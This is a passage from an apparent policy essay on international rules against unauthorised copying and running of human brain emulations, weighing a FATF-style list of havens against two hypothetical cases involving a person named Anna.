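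The members could avoid part of this dispute by first agreeing on rules for stolen scans. A country that doubts whether emulations are conscious could still accept that nobody may copy or run a scan of someone's brain without permission, much as many countries already protect medical records. That standard would cover Anna in both test cases, but not an emulation whose host had permission to run the scan.

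The list also works only if members can withhold something that the haven cannot easily replace. In the commercial case, a small country that depends on foreign chips and banks might well give in, and a ban there would remove the main legal obstacle to a German request for help. But Nauru spent more than five years on the FATF's list, and a fast emulation would experience that time as decades. The operator would have plenty of warning and could send Anna's model to another country in nine days. Members would therefore have to press all the likely havens at once, and even then they would do more for future victims than for Anna.

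In the solitary case, Germany already forbids what the employee is doing in his spare room, so pressure on other countries would not help the police find him. It might only leave him fewer places to flee if they found him by other means.
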